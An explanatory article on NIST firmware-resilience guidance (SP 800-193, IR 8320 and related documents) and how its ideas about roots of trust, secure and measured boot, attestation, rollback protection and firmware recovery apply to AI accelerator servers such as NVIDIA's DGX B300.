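# NIST guidance on hardware roots of trust and firmware resilience, applied to AI accelerators

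## What the NIST guidance is and the ideas it rests on

Firmware is the low-level software on a device that controls its hardware. In a server, one firmware program prepares the processor and memory and then loads the operating system, while others run on the network card, disk controller, management chip and graphics processor. Since 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on how a computer can resist tampering with its firmware, show which firmware it is running, recover from corruption and pass inspection on delivery. NIST wrote this guidance mainly for PCs, servers and cloud platforms. Operators of AI data centers now face the same problems with accelerators, the processors built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs and TPUs.

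Firmware is attractive to attackers because it runs before and beneath the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system does not replace it. NIST gives the example of LoJax, which became known in 2018. A hacking group called Sednit, or Fancy Bear, added a malicious module to the start-up firmware in a victim's flash memory, and the module put malware back on the Windows disk each time the computer started. ESET, the security company whose researchers found LoJax, reported on its news site that even replacing the hard disk did not remove it, and that the owner had to rewrite the flash memory by hand or replace the motherboard (WeLiveSecurity, 2018).

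Such an attack on one laptop is a nuisance, but Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Security* that in a cloud data center it often means rebuilding or replacing machines server by server, which can take weeks. They thought these attacks were still rare but increasing, and their list of firmware that an attacker might modify includes that of "various accelerator cards".

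### Kinds of document and how much weight they carry

NIST publishes its computer-security work in several series, and a document's series gives a fair idea of its weight. A Special Publication in the 800 series (SP 800-something) is usually a guideline, with statements that a product can meet or fail to meet. An Interagency or Internal Report (IR) explains a technology or describes a prototype. A practice guide, numbered SP 1800, comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, whose staff build and test an example system with vendors, then write down how they did it. Readers can copy the system, but the guide doesn't really set requirements for them to comply with. For *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, the staff combined commercial and open-source tools to check information that manufacturers had stored in each device.

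When a vendor says its product complies with SP 800-147, the first of NIST's firmware guidelines, it is making its own claim, because NIST runs no certification or formal test for that guideline. Firmware Security's blog post *NIST SP 800-193* includes an email interview with Andrew Regenscheid, the NIST author of most of the firmware guidelines, who explained what compliance requires. The vendor need only be able to assert that its product meets every "shall" statement in one section. The "should" statements are recommendations, and they include protection against rollback (putting an old, flawed version of the firmware back), so a compliant product may lack it. Regenscheid mentioned two outside tools that can give some assurance, MITRE's Copernicus and Intel's CHIPSEC.

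### Who has to follow the guidance

NIST isn't a regulator. Its authority here comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes it responsible for security standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for federal information systems. Federal agencies are the closest to being required to follow its guidance. The Secretary of Commerce can make standards binding on them. Special Publications rank below those standards, but the White House budget office, in Circular A-130, tells agencies to apply NIST's guidelines, with some latitude in how they do it.

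According to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of what became SP 800-193, the guidelines do not apply to national security systems without the express approval of the officials who set policy for those systems. These are roughly the military, intelligence and classified systems. Use is voluntary for organizations outside government.

A company has to follow the guidance when a customer writes it into a contract. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), the announcement of the final SP 800-193, recommends the document for procurement strategies as well as for engineers. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, named procurement requirements as one way to lower the economic barriers to secure chips. But an AI company that buys accelerators for its own data center and trains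 its own models there doesn't have to follow any of these documents unless a customer, an insurer or a law requires it.

### The documents

The first guideline in the series, SP 800-147, covered only the BIOS, the traditional name for a PC's start-up firmware, and focused mainly on ensuring that updates to it carry a valid signature. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) covered the same subject for servers. SP 800-193 then widened the scope to the whole platform, NIST's word for all the hardware and firmware that a computer needs to start and run. A platform can include tens or hundreds of small controllers, and Regenscheid's draft mentions graphics processors among them.

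A second branch of the guidance covers the cloud, and NIST treats IR 8320 as its foundation. The lettered parts of IR 8320 are example implementations that others can use as a template. The main report has co-authors from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Cisco and an appendix on each company's technology, but no appendix on Nvidia's.

| Document | Date | Subject | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
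| SP 800-147 | April 2011 | Protecting PC start-up firmware, mainly through signed updates | Final; also an international standard, ISO/IEC 19678:2015 |
| SP 800-155 | December 2011 | Measuring PC start-up firmware and reporting the result | Draft, never final; withdrawn October 2024 |
| SP 800-147B | August 2014 | Protecting server start-up firmware | Final |
| IR 7904 | December 2015 | Prototype that keeps cloud workloads on servers in approved locations | Final |
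| SP 800-193 | May 2018 | Protecting all platform firmware, detecting corruption and recovering from it | Final |
| IR 8320 | May 2022 | Overview of hardware-based security for cloud servers | Final |
| IR 8320A | June 2021 | Prototype for containers (packaged applications) on trusted servers | Final |
| IR 8320B | April 2022 | Policy rules for containers on trusted servers | Final |
| IR 8320C | April 2022 | Managing machine identities, such as cryptographic keys | Draft |
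| IR 8320D | February 2023 | Protecting machine identities while they are in use | Draft |
| IR 8320E | May 2026 | Protecting the data of AI workloads in the cloud | Draft |
| SP 1800-19 | April 2022 | Practice guide: a trusted hybrid cloud | Final |
| SP 800-161 Rev. 1 | May 2022 | Managing supply-chain risk | Final |
| SP 1800-34 | December 2022 | Practice guide: checking that a computer arrived as its maker built it | Final |

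NIST's *The NCCoE Releases Three Publications on Trusted Cloud and Hardware-Enabled Security* announced part C as a draft, with comments due in June 2022. Part D, *Hardware-Enabled Security* by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2023), has remained a draft since it appeared. The newest draft is part E, *Hardware-Enabled Security* by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), which deals with AI and was open for comment until July 13, 2026.

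NIST never finished SP 800-155, its one guideline devoted to measuring firmware and reporting the measurements. *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011) sets out what vendors must build so that a desktop or laptop can record the state of its firmware and send that record to a central authority. Regenscheid told Firmware Security that a new draft with material on servers would follow, and then a final version, but NIST published neither. It retired the document on October 25, 2024 (the cover sheet misprints the number as 800-115, which is a different publication). By then NIST had contributed the technical content to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, and it now refers readers to that group's specification and to SP 1800-34. Anyone who wants firm requirements for measuring firmware and reporting the results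 has to look in industry specifications.

NIST has not revised SP 800-193 since publishing it in May 2018. Its *News & Updates* page lists revisions of many other documents from late June to December 2, 2026, but none of SP 800-193. NIST posted a first draft of SP 800-239, a security analysis of AI data centers, on July 27, 2026.

### A server starts up

An example server can illustrate the ideas behind all these documents. When someone presses its power button, it runs four pieces of code in order. The first is a small program that the chip maker fixed in the processor at the factory. This program starts the UEFI firmware (the modern successor to the BIOS), which is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. The UEFI firmware starts a boot loader on the disk, and the boot loader starts the operating system.

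Each piece needs some way to check the next, and a *hash* is part of that check. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Bartock and colleagues use *measurement* to mean the hash of a piece of firmware, a piece of software or a configuration file.

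A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. A *digital signature* does, using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The firmware maker keeps the private key secret and distributes the public key. To release a firmware image m, the maker computes σ = Sign(private key, H(m)) and ships σ with m. The server computes H(m) itself and runs Verify(public key, H(m), σ), which returns true only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that image. Verification doesn't test the firmware's quality. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so rollback has to be handled separately.

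In the example, the UEFI firmware can check the boot loader, and the processor's built-in program can check the UEFI firmware, but no earlier code can check the built-in program. That makes it a *root of trust*, a component that other security functions depend on and that users must trust because, in Regenscheid's words, "its misbehavior cannot be detected". "Trust" here means dependence, and a device depends on its root whether or not anybody has good grounds for confidence in it. Regenscheid's draft makes the vendor responsible for those grounds.

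Many designers put the root of trust in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with it, as NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains. Bartock and colleagues note that although an attacker can overwrite a root that exists only as firmware, the manufacturer can't repair a flaw in one that nobody can change. They suggest keeping the root as small as possible to reduce the chance of such flaws.

A *chain of trust* is a sequence of components in which each checks or measures the next before handing over control. The server's chain runs from the processor to the UEFI firmware, the boot loader and the operating system. Each component can check only what comes after it, so it can't correct a failure earlier in the chain. If the boot loader starts an operating system without checking or measuring it, the earlier checks don't protect that operating system. A server also has more than one chain. A device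 with its own controller and firmware, such as a disk controller, may need its own root of trust, and so may an accelerator card.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The phrase "checks or measures" covers two things a server can do as it boots. In *secure boot*, each component verifies the signature on the next one and does not run it if the check fails. In *measured boot*, each component computes the hash of the next one, records it and then runs that component, whatever the hash is. The record usually goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component that stores keys and measurements. Code that runs later in the same boot can add entries to the TPM's record but can't erase earlier ones.

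Suppose an attacker replaces the boot loader on the example server. Under secure boot, the UEFI firmware finds that the loader's signature doesn't match and stops the boot. Under measured boot, the bad loader runs and can do damage, but the firmware has already recorded its hash in the TPM.

Suppose instead that the attacker installs last year's boot loader, which has a valid signature and a known hole. A plain signature check lets it through, but its measurement differs from the current version's, so anyone who compares the two can detect the substitution. If the owner builds a custom operating system that no vendor has signed, secure boot blocks it until the owner enrolls their own key, while measured boot only records it. The two methods complement each other, and a server can use both in the same start. Bartock and colleagues therefore distinguish the root that verifies the first component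 from the root that takes the first measurement.

The name causes some confusion because Secure Boot, with capitals, is also a specific feature that entered the UEFI specification in 2012. The basic idea, according to CrowdStrike's *Enhancing Secure Boot Chain on Fedora 29*, is that the UEFI firmware passes control only to boot loaders that it can verify against keys, signatures and hashes stored in advance. In the example server, the checking therefore starts at the second piece of code, and the feature does not check the UEFI firmware itself.

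ESET's white paper on LoJax gave inaccurate advice about Secure Boot, which the company corrected on October 9, 2018. ESET explained that Secure Boot would not have protected against the attack, because it guards against malicious components from outside the flash chip and LoJax was inside it. According to ESET, a root of trust in the processor, such as Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, would have worked. If properly configured, it would have kept the machine from starting after the tampering. In January 2019, Firmware Security's *NSA Lojax guidance incorrectly still says Secure Boot is a mitigation* (2019) found that the National Security Agency's public guidance still recommended turning on Secure Boot against LoJax.

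Measured boot has the same weakness if the code for its first step is stored in rewritable flash, because malware that can rewrite the flash can also change the code that takes the first measurement. When a vendor says that an accelerator "supports secure boot", a customer still needs to find out which code does the first check and whether anyone can change it.

### Attestation and the two keys

*Attestation* is a signed report of the measurements that lets a party elsewhere judge the server's state. That party, or the service that checks the report for it, is the *verifier*. In the simplest version, the verifier sends the server a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with its recorded measurements and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature, uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and compares the measurements with *reference values*, the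 hashes that approved versions should produce. If they match, the verifier can, for instance, release the key that decrypts a customer's data.

Reference values should ideally come from the vendor. Where vendors supply none, Regenscheid suggested to Firmware Security, an organization could set up a couple of machines itself and record the values they report. This is practical, but it shows only that later machines match the first ones. If those arrived with bad firmware, later machines with the same firmware would pass the check.

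The checks described so far concern what the server started. An administrator who controls a correctly started operating system can usually still read whatever is in memory. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data are shielded from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. On the example server, a customer could run a program inside a TEE, ask for an attestation of that area alone, and send in the data only after checking the attestation. This approach is usually called *confidential computing*, and IR 8320E applies it to AI workloads.

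Secure boot and attestation both rely on signatures, but they put opposite demands on the hardware. For secure boot, the device needs only a public key, while the manufacturer keeps the matching private key. The public key isn't secret, and a manufacturer can put the same one in every unit it ships. The device may store just a hash of the key, as Regenscheid's draft allows for firmware updates. The full key then comes with the firmware image, and the device hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash before using the key. The hardware has to prevent anyone from replacing the stored key or hash, because an attacker who substitutes their own can sign firmware that the device will accept.

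For attestation, a device must hold a private key and keep it secret for as long as anyone relies on its reports. The secure-boot key stored in a server, by contrast, does not need to be secret, and the manufacturer could publish it. A TPM, as Bartock and colleagues describe it, decrypts the private part of a key only inside itself, which ties the key to one platform. Anyone who extracts an attestation key, including the server's owner, can use any computer to sign a report with whatever measurements they like, even for a machine that does not exist, and the report will pass the verifier's check.

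## List the devices in an AI server that need protection

Owners can't protect firmware they don't know about, so securing an AI server starts with listing the parts that contain firmware. NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a convenient example because the company publishes both its hardware specifications and its firmware versions. It is a current server with eight GPUs, sold for AI work ranging from analytics to training and running models.

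Most of the firmware is on two sliding trays. The motherboard tray resembles an ordinary server. It has two Intel host processors (which run the operating system), their start-up firmware, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which administrators manage the server without the operating system. The GPU tray has the eight GPUs, the switches that connect them, eight network cards and a second management controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC.

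An administrator can list the firmware versions with a command-line tool. The example output in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries, and only eight of them are the GPUs' main firmware. The output omits a TPM, two kinds of solid-state drive and an Intel network chip, which are listed in the August 2026 release notes, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*. The table below combines these lists with the hardware specifications.

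| Part | Number | Needed for | Separate root of trust listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors | 2 | Starting | No |
| Start-up firmware (BIOS) | 1 | Starting | Yes |
| BMC | 1 | Starting and repair | Yes |
| Programmable logic chips (CPLDs) | 4 | Starting | No |
| Boot drives | 2 | Starting | No |
| Power supplies | 12 | Starting (at least three) | No |
| Roots of trust on the motherboard tray | 2 | Starting | n/a |
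| TPM | 1 | Full function | No |
| PCIe switches (for internal connections) | 2 | Full function | No |
| Cache drives | 8 | Full function | No |
| BlueField-3 cards (storage and management networks) | 2 | Full function | No |
| Ethernet chip | 1 | Full function | No |
| GPUs | 8 | Full function | No |
| HMC | 1 | Full function | Yes |
| Programmable logic on the GPU tray (FPGA) | 1 | Full function | Yes |
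| NVSwitch chips (connect the GPUs) | 2 | Full function | Yes, one each |
| NVLink management network chip | 1 | Full function | Yes |
| ConnectX-8 cards (cluster network) | 8 | Full function | No |
| Roots of trust on the GPU tray | 5 | Full function | n/a |

That makes 64 parts from at least five companies: NVIDIA, Intel, Broadcom, Micron and Delta. The true number may be higher, because the example output has twelve more entries with the unexplained label "SMA" (eight for the GPU modules and four for the ConnectX cards). It also has a separate entry for each GPU's InfoROM, a small store of data about the board.

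In the output's "Up-To-Date" column, 23 of the 70 entries have a "No", including all twelve power supplies, but in each case the update package contained no version to compare. One GPU has a "No" even though it runs the same version as the other seven. The entries called CX7NIC seem, from their version numbers, to be the BlueField-3 cards. Altered firmware could report the old version number, so the number can't replace a measurement of the firmware. Installed firmware also may not be running yet. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, an update to a CPLD or a separate root of trust takes effect only after someone cuts the power to the whole server.

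Another manufacturer's server with the same GPUs can have a different list of devices. The Supermicro server in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) has four large power supplies instead of twelve. NVIDIA also sells a version of the DGX B300 with no power supplies of its own, which draws power from shelves elsewhere in the rack. Any firmware in those shelves is missing from the server's inventory, although the server can't run without the shelves.

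### Critical platform devices

SP 800-193 sets requirements for each device because a platform's parts often come from different vendors. Regenscheid introduced the term *critical platform devices* in the 2017 draft to judge the platform as a whole. These are the devices "necessary to minimally restore operation of the system" and sufficient to restore complete functionality.

This definition has two possible readings. On a narrow reading, the critical devices are a small core from which an administrator can repair everything else. In the DGX B300, those would be roughly the rows marked "Starting", which cover 24 of the 64 parts and no GPUs. A GPU would not be critical as long as a healthy motherboard could reload its firmware. On a broad reading, a device is critical if the server can't do its full job without it, so every row in the table counts. The broad reading makes more sense for an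 AI server, since a DGX B300 that starts without working GPUs is of little use to its owner. But Regenscheid leaves platform vendors to work out which devices beyond his examples are in scope, so the third column of the table is a judgment based on each part's function.

Both readings are about getting a server working again, which reflects the draft's focus on destructive attacks. If malicious firmware made a GPU copy data while doing its normal work, someone checking only whether the server runs would find nothing to restore. An owner who cares about theft also has to ask what data an attacker could reach by controlling each part.

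Assessing parts one at a time can be misleading, as the power supplies show. The DGX B300 has twelve and starts as long as three work, so no single one is critical. With fewer than three, only the BMC is available. The extra supplies protect against random faults, but much less against a firmware attack, because all twelve run the same firmware in NVIDIA's example. An attacker who found a way to corrupt one could presumably corrupt ten and keep the server from starting.

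### Protected, Recoverable and Resilient

Regenscheid's draft has three grades for a whole platform:

- A platform is *Protected* if every critical device resists unauthorized changes to its firmware and important settings, for instance by accepting only signed updates. It need not be able to repair itself. A device that detects damage it can't repair may at least alert an administrator or stop running.
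- A platform is *Recoverable* if every critical device can detect corruption and restore a good version.
- A platform is *Resilient* if every critical device does all of this. Regenscheid calls this the desired end state.

Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*, a vendor summary of the final version, also defines a Resilient platform as one that meets the requirements for both other grades.

The names sound like steps on a ladder, but Protected and Recoverable are separate properties. A device might accept any firmware an attacker sends it and still be able to return to a clean copy afterwards. And because each grade applies to every critical device, one weak type of part can determine the result for the whole server. Suppose that every part of a DGX B300 is critical and meets all the guidelines, apart from the weaknesses in the left column. (These cases are invented, and NVIDIA's listing gives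 no grades.)

| Weakness | Grade of the whole server |
|---|---|
| None | Resilient |
| The GPUs can't restore corrupted firmware | Protected |
| The power supplies accept unsigned firmware, but can detect corruption and restore a good version | Recoverable |
| Both of these | None |

In the last case, 44 of the 64 parts meet every guideline, but the server doesn't reach any grade. The GPUs keep it from being Recoverable, and the power supplies keep it from being Protected.

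The grade also depends on which devices the vendor considers critical. If the vendor in the second case left the GPUs off its list, it could call the same server Resilient. A buyer who sees one of these grades in a data sheet should therefore ask for the vendor's list of critical devices and check whether it includes the accelerators, the switches between them and the network cards.

### Devices that depend on other devices

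A small controller may not have its own root of trust for checking updates, detecting corruption or restoring firmware. Regenscheid calls a device that relies on another for these functions a *symbiont device*, and the one it relies on a *host device*. The host device need not be the host processor. The two can meet a guideline together, but only if the host device itself meets the guidelines for the functions it provides. If a root of trust checks the firmware of a switch, for example, a weakness in that root of trust also weakens the switch's protection.

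The last column of the inventory suggests where the DGX B300 has such pairs. NVIDIA lists seven "external" roots of trust, which sit outside the parts they serve. Two serve the BIOS and the BMC on the motherboard tray. The other five serve the HMC, the FPGA, the NVLink management chip and the two NVSwitch chips on the GPU tray. NVIDIA doesn't use NIST's terms in the listing, but if these roots check or restore firmware that the parts can't check or restore themselves, the parts are symbionts and the roots are their host devices. All five roots on the GPU tray run the same firmware version in the example, so a flaw in that version could affect every part that depends on them.

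A part marked "No" in that column may still be protected by a root of trust inside it. For the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 cards, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation that relies on a hardware root of trust either inside the device or outside it. The arrangement can vary within one machine. In the switch system for another NVIDIA product, the GB200, the key that identifies a part is in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the part, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. An owner has to find out which arrangement each type of part uses before deciding which ones are symbionts.

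Some devices only deliver updates, and Regenscheid's draft doesn't require other devices to trust them. For example, an administrator can send new firmware to a DGX B300 through its BMC, which an attacker might control. If the GPU or a separate host device checks the firmware's signature, a compromised BMC can withhold the update but can't substitute the attacker's own. If the GPU relied on the BMC to check the signature, the BMC would be the GPU's host device and would have to meet the guidelines for that function.

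### How NIST describes GPUs

GPUs have been in the scope of SP 800-193 since at least the 2017 draft. Regenscheid lists them there with storage controllers, network controllers and service processors, as devices that are "highly-privileged and needed for systems to behave securely and reliably". But he describes the GPU as part of a personal computer, calling it the primary output device in client platforms, and warns that attackers could use it to attack the rest of the system. One possible route is the expansion ROM, which is firmware on the card that the host processor runs during startup.

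In the neighboring entries, Regenscheid warns that a compromised network card could send data out or intercept traffic, and that a compromised drive could expose the data on it, but he doesn't mention data on the GPU. The omission was reasonable enough for a part that mostly drew the screen, but it doesn't fit the DGX B300, where even an administrator's remote screen goes through the BMC.

Regenscheid intended the guidelines for any computing device with firmware and wrote that his list is not exhaustive, so they cover an AI accelerator such as a TPU even though he doesn't name TPUs. The draft contains no advice for manufacturers on which functions and settings of an accelerator matter most. It also covers only the platform. Regenscheid excludes the program that loads the operating system because the owner can replace it without changing the hardware or firmware. By the same reasoning, the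 GPU driver, which NVIDIA supplies with the DGX operating system, is outside the draft's scope.

IR 8320, by Bartock and colleagues, is closer to the data center because its platform is a server and its targets include accelerator cards. Five companies have an appendix in the report. One of them, AMD, also makes accelerators, but its appendix covers features of its host processors: secure boot for the platform and the isolation of memory and virtual machines. The report invited other companies to contribute examples.

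The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US program for evaluating the security of commercial products, also lists GPUs among typical platform devices in a 2020 draft for its *General-Purpose Computing Platform Protection Profile*. NIAP asks that a platform detect changes to its hardware as well as its firmware. It assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine, which is doubtful if the person under suspicion owns it.

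NIST's work on high-performance computing, meaning large clusters for scientific and AI workloads, reflects how accelerators are used today. In a presentation, Guo (2024) described compute nodes with GPUs, TPUs and smart network cards that speed up particular applications. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* announced the final version of SP 800-234 on May 4, 2026. SP 800-234 adapts 60 security controls from NIST's general catalog, SP 800-53, to these clusters, and NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* lists AI training as one of the clusters' uses. The draft SP 800-239 covers AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a response to the call for new technical standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

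These documents have a different audience from SP 800-193, which is mainly for engineers who design devices. NIST wrote SP 800-234 for security managers, compliance officers and administrators who look after a cluster. An engineer who wants to know how an accelerator should protect its own firmware still has to start from SP 800-193 and work out what its general requirements mean for a GPU.

### What is different in a data center

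While a model is running, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are in the accelerators' memory. The DGX B300's GPUs have 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB in total, slightly more than the 2 TB of ordinary memory the server comes with. Regenscheid describes an attacker who takes over the GPU to get somewhere else. An attacker who wants to steal a model might not need to go further, because malicious firmware on the GPU could already be next to the weights.

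The data also moves along paths that avoid the host processors. The GPUs exchange it through the NVSwitch chips at up to 1.8 TB per second each, and NVIDIA gives a total of 14.4 TB per second for all eight. The ConnectX-8 cards are on the GPU tray and connect directly to the GPUs, so GPUs in different servers can exchange data without using either server's host processors. Security software on the host processor may not detect this traffic. The host processor still matters because it runs the driver and assigns work to the GPUs, but a clean start-up on the motherboard tray is little evidence that the firmware on the GPU tray is sound.

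This makes the switches and network cards more important than they appear in an inventory. Two NVSwitch chips carry the traffic among the eight GPUs, and malicious firmware on one of them might be able to read or alter that traffic unless the GPUs encrypt it. The server has 14 network ports: eight for the cluster, four on the BlueField-3 cards, one for ordinary Ethernet and one for the BMC. In the clusters that Guo describes, the fast network among compute nodes is separate from the slower one that connects them to management systems. An owner who monitors only the management network would miss data that leaves a GPU through a cluster port.

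## Protect firmware, detect corruption and restore it

After listing the devices, an owner needs to know what each one does when someone tries to change its firmware. Regenscheid sets requirements for three functions in the 2017 draft of SP 800-193. Protection keeps unauthorized changes out, detection finds the ones that get in anyway, and recovery puts a good version back. Each function depends on its own root of trust:

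- The root of trust for update checks the signature on new firmware. It contains the checking algorithm and a store of public keys.
- The root of trust for detection checks the installed firmware before the device runs it.
- The root of trust for recovery obtains a good firmware image and restores it.

One chip can contain all three roots of trust, or a platform can spread them over several chips. Either way, the design must prevent unauthorized changes to them and interference from software that runs under the host's operating system. The firmware must also treat all input from that software as untrusted, including requests from a GPU's own driver.

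A hypothetical accelerator card illustrates how protection, detection and recovery work together. The card has a small boot program fixed in the chip and a separate flash memory with two regions, A and B, each big enough for one firmware image. The card is running firmware version 1.3 from region A. An attacker has taken over the server's BMC and wants the card to run malicious firmware.

### Protection

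The attacker first tries the normal update route and sends the card a modified copy of version 1.3. Regenscheid requires this route to check a digital signature before the device finishes storing the update. This route must also be the only way to change the firmware, with an exception for people who are physically at the machine. A device can check the image in working memory before writing it to flash, or write it to a spare region and make that region active only after the check passes. The example card writes the image to its spare region, B, finds that the signature is wrong, and keeps using region A.

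The spare region also helps with accidents. If the administrator sends the card a genuine new version, 1.4, and the power fails halfway through, region B will contain half an image. Region A will be intact and still active, so the card will restart with version 1.3. A card with only one region would have overwritten part of the firmware it needed to start. Regenscheid requires that the code that performs updates still work, or be recoverable at the next restart, after a power failure in the middle of a write.

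The attacker next tries to write to the flash memory directly. Regenscheid requires write protection on the flash regions that contain firmware. This protection must always be on, or come on before the device runs any code outside the update mechanism, and the attacker must have no way around it. A debugging port or forgotten maintenance command that let someone write unsigned firmware would break this rule, however good the signature check on the normal route was.

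Regenscheid calls an image with a valid signature authentic. Installing it also requires authorization, which normally comes from the owner. By taking over the BMC, the attacker may have gained the administrator's permission to update the card. The signature check still stops a forged image, but not an authentic one that the owner would not have chosen.

### Rollback to an old version

The attacker can therefore try a genuine but old version with a known security hole. One common defense gives each release a security version number, s, which the manufacturer raises only when a release closes a hole that matters. The device stores a minimum, c, and runs an image only if its signature is valid and s ≥ c. The minimum can go up but never down. Suppose the card's minimum is 2:

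| Release | Change | s | Allowed when c = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | First release with features the owner needs | 1 | No |
| 1.2 | Closes a security hole | 2 | Yes |
| 1.3 | Runs faster | 2 | Yes |
| 1.4 | Closes another security hole | 3 | Yes |

The owner can return from 1.3 to 1.2 if the faster version turns out to be unstable, but the attacker can't install 1.1. Regenscheid wants to allow returning to 1.2 because it can be the quickest way to deal with a bad update.

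SP 800-147 only recommended rollback protection. In the SP 800-193 draft, the update mechanism "shall be capable of" preventing unauthorized rollback to a vulnerable version. This requirement is stronger, but the protection works only if someone uses it. For example, if the owner installed version 1.2 but nobody raised the minimum from 1 to 2, version 1.1 would still run.

Raising the minimum too early is also risky. If the card had set the minimum to 3 as soon as the update to 1.4 began, the power failure would have left it with half of version 1.4 in region B and a version in region A that it was no longer allowed to run. It is safer to raise the minimum after the new version has started successfully.

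### Settings, and people at the machine

An attacker may not need to change the firmware if changing its settings has the same effect. Regenscheid calls settings that affect security or correct operation *critical data*. Other software may change them only through interfaces that the device defines, the device must check that new values are well formed, and an administrator must authorize the change. The factory defaults need at least as much protection as the code.

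Regenscheid acknowledges that checking the form of a setting has limited value, because malicious software can use the proper interface to enter a valid but harmful value. On an accelerator, the most worrying setting is probably the one that turns on debugging, and "on" would pass a check of form. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open root-of-trust design, gives the example of a debug feature that lets an operator read any customer's unencrypted data.

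In a *secure local update*, a device may accept new firmware without a signature check if an authorized person proves they are at the machine, for example by pressing a button or moving a jumper on the circuit board. This can restore a device that is too badly corrupted for a normal update, or install an older version on a device that otherwise blocks rollback. A command from a remote console doesn't count as proof of presence, and neither does any signal that malware could imitate.

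Manufacturers don't have to offer this exception. In a large data center, someone would have to walk to each machine to use it, and the firmware's security would depend on who can enter the room. Regenscheid warns that devices with this feature may be vulnerable to rogue administrators, but the guidelines don't cover the physical security measures these devices need.

### Detection

Suppose the attacker now finds a flaw in version 1.3's update code and uses it to put a malicious image in region A. The card keeps running the copy of version 1.3 it loaded into memory at startup, so its behavior doesn't change right away. At the next restart, the boot program in the chip checks the image in region A, finds that the signature is wrong and doesn't run it.

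This works because the attacker could change the flash memory but not the boot program. Regenscheid requires that an attack on the firmware not by itself defeat the detector or the information it uses. If the card compared its firmware with a hash stored in the same unprotected flash, the attacker could replace both.

The requirement is weaker for some programmable logic chips, such as FPGAs and CPLDs. They load a configuration file instead of ordinary firmware, and some can't check it cryptographically. Regenscheid lets those chips instead use a hardware mechanism that detects a failed load. That would catch a damaged file, but presumably not a malicious one that loads correctly. The DGX B300 has four CPLDs and an FPGA, so an owner should ask which kind of check each one has.

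The 2017 draft requires that a detector be able to start a recovery ("shall"). CHIPS Alliance's list of SP 800-193 requirements only recommends this ("should"), so a product could meet the guideline without it. Both documents recommend alerts and log entries but don't require them, so a buyer who wants to learn about an attack as well as survive it has to ask for those functions separately.

The largest gap is the time between restarts. A server that trains a model may run for weeks, and a check at startup can't find malicious code that gets into memory afterwards. *Peacock* (2026) describes a research system for a related problem on the host processor. The system monitors the UEFI firmware as it runs, protects the integrity of the monitoring records and lets a remote party verify them. It is based on the premise that Secure Boot and signature checks aren't enough against attackers who act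 after those checks finish.

NIST has also begun to look at this gap. In white paper CSWP 52, Rekhi and Venkataramani (2026) propose reconfiguring the firmware of a computer's existing components so that they also act as monitors. Each component would passively observe the traffic on a shared connection, or bus, and share what it learned with the others. The components would then use a consensus algorithm to identify one that an attacker had compromised. Using several monitors makes sense because any one of them might be compromised.

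The idea might suit the management connections in an AI server, where several devices often share the same wires. It is harder to apply to traffic among GPUs because that traffic passes through switches, so a GPU can't normally observe what two others send each other. In its announcement, *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems* (2026), NIST calls the paper an early step, and the paper doesn't add a requirement to SP 800-193.

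### Recovery

The example card has rejected the image in region A, and region B still contains half of version 1.4 from the interrupted update, so the card has no usable firmware in its own flash. Regenscheid requires that an attack on the active firmware must not, by itself, make a device unrecoverable, and recommends protecting the recovery image independently of the firmware in use. A third region that ordinary updates couldn't modify would have given the card a local backup.

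Without one, the card needs an image from elsewhere. Regenscheid allows either local or network recovery and recommends supporting both. Local recovery is usually faster and works without a connection, but many small devices don't have room for a second image. Network recovery needs a signature check on the image before the device restores it. In the example, images reach the card through the BMC, which the attacker controls and could use to block the repair. The administrator should therefore repair the BMC first and then send the card version 1.4.

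It matters that this is version 1.4, because the attacker got in through a flaw in 1.3 and could do so again if 1.3 were restored. Regenscheid warns about this cycle of attack and recovery, which can happen when an administrator's policy names a fixed version to restore. A local backup has a similar weakness because it tends to be old. The draft says only that recovery "should" protect against an unauthorized return to a vulnerable version, while the corresponding rule for updates uses "shall". It suggests recovering in stages if necessary, so a device might start from an old backup and then update itself before it goes back to work.

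Regenscheid describes three degrees of automation. A device can carry out the whole recovery itself, start it and then wait for a person, or do nothing until a person starts it. Automatic recovery is attractive if an attack affects many machines, because repairing 1,000 servers by hand takes 500 hours of work if each takes half an hour. But an administrator may prefer to be told first and decide what happens next, especially if the attack might still be in progress.

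A fast repair can also destroy evidence. Writing version 1.4 over region A would erase the malicious image, which might be the best clue to who the attacker was and which other machines they had reached. Regenscheid recommends that devices save a copy of the attacked image where practical. An accelerator with little spare flash would probably have to send the copy to another machine before the repair begins.

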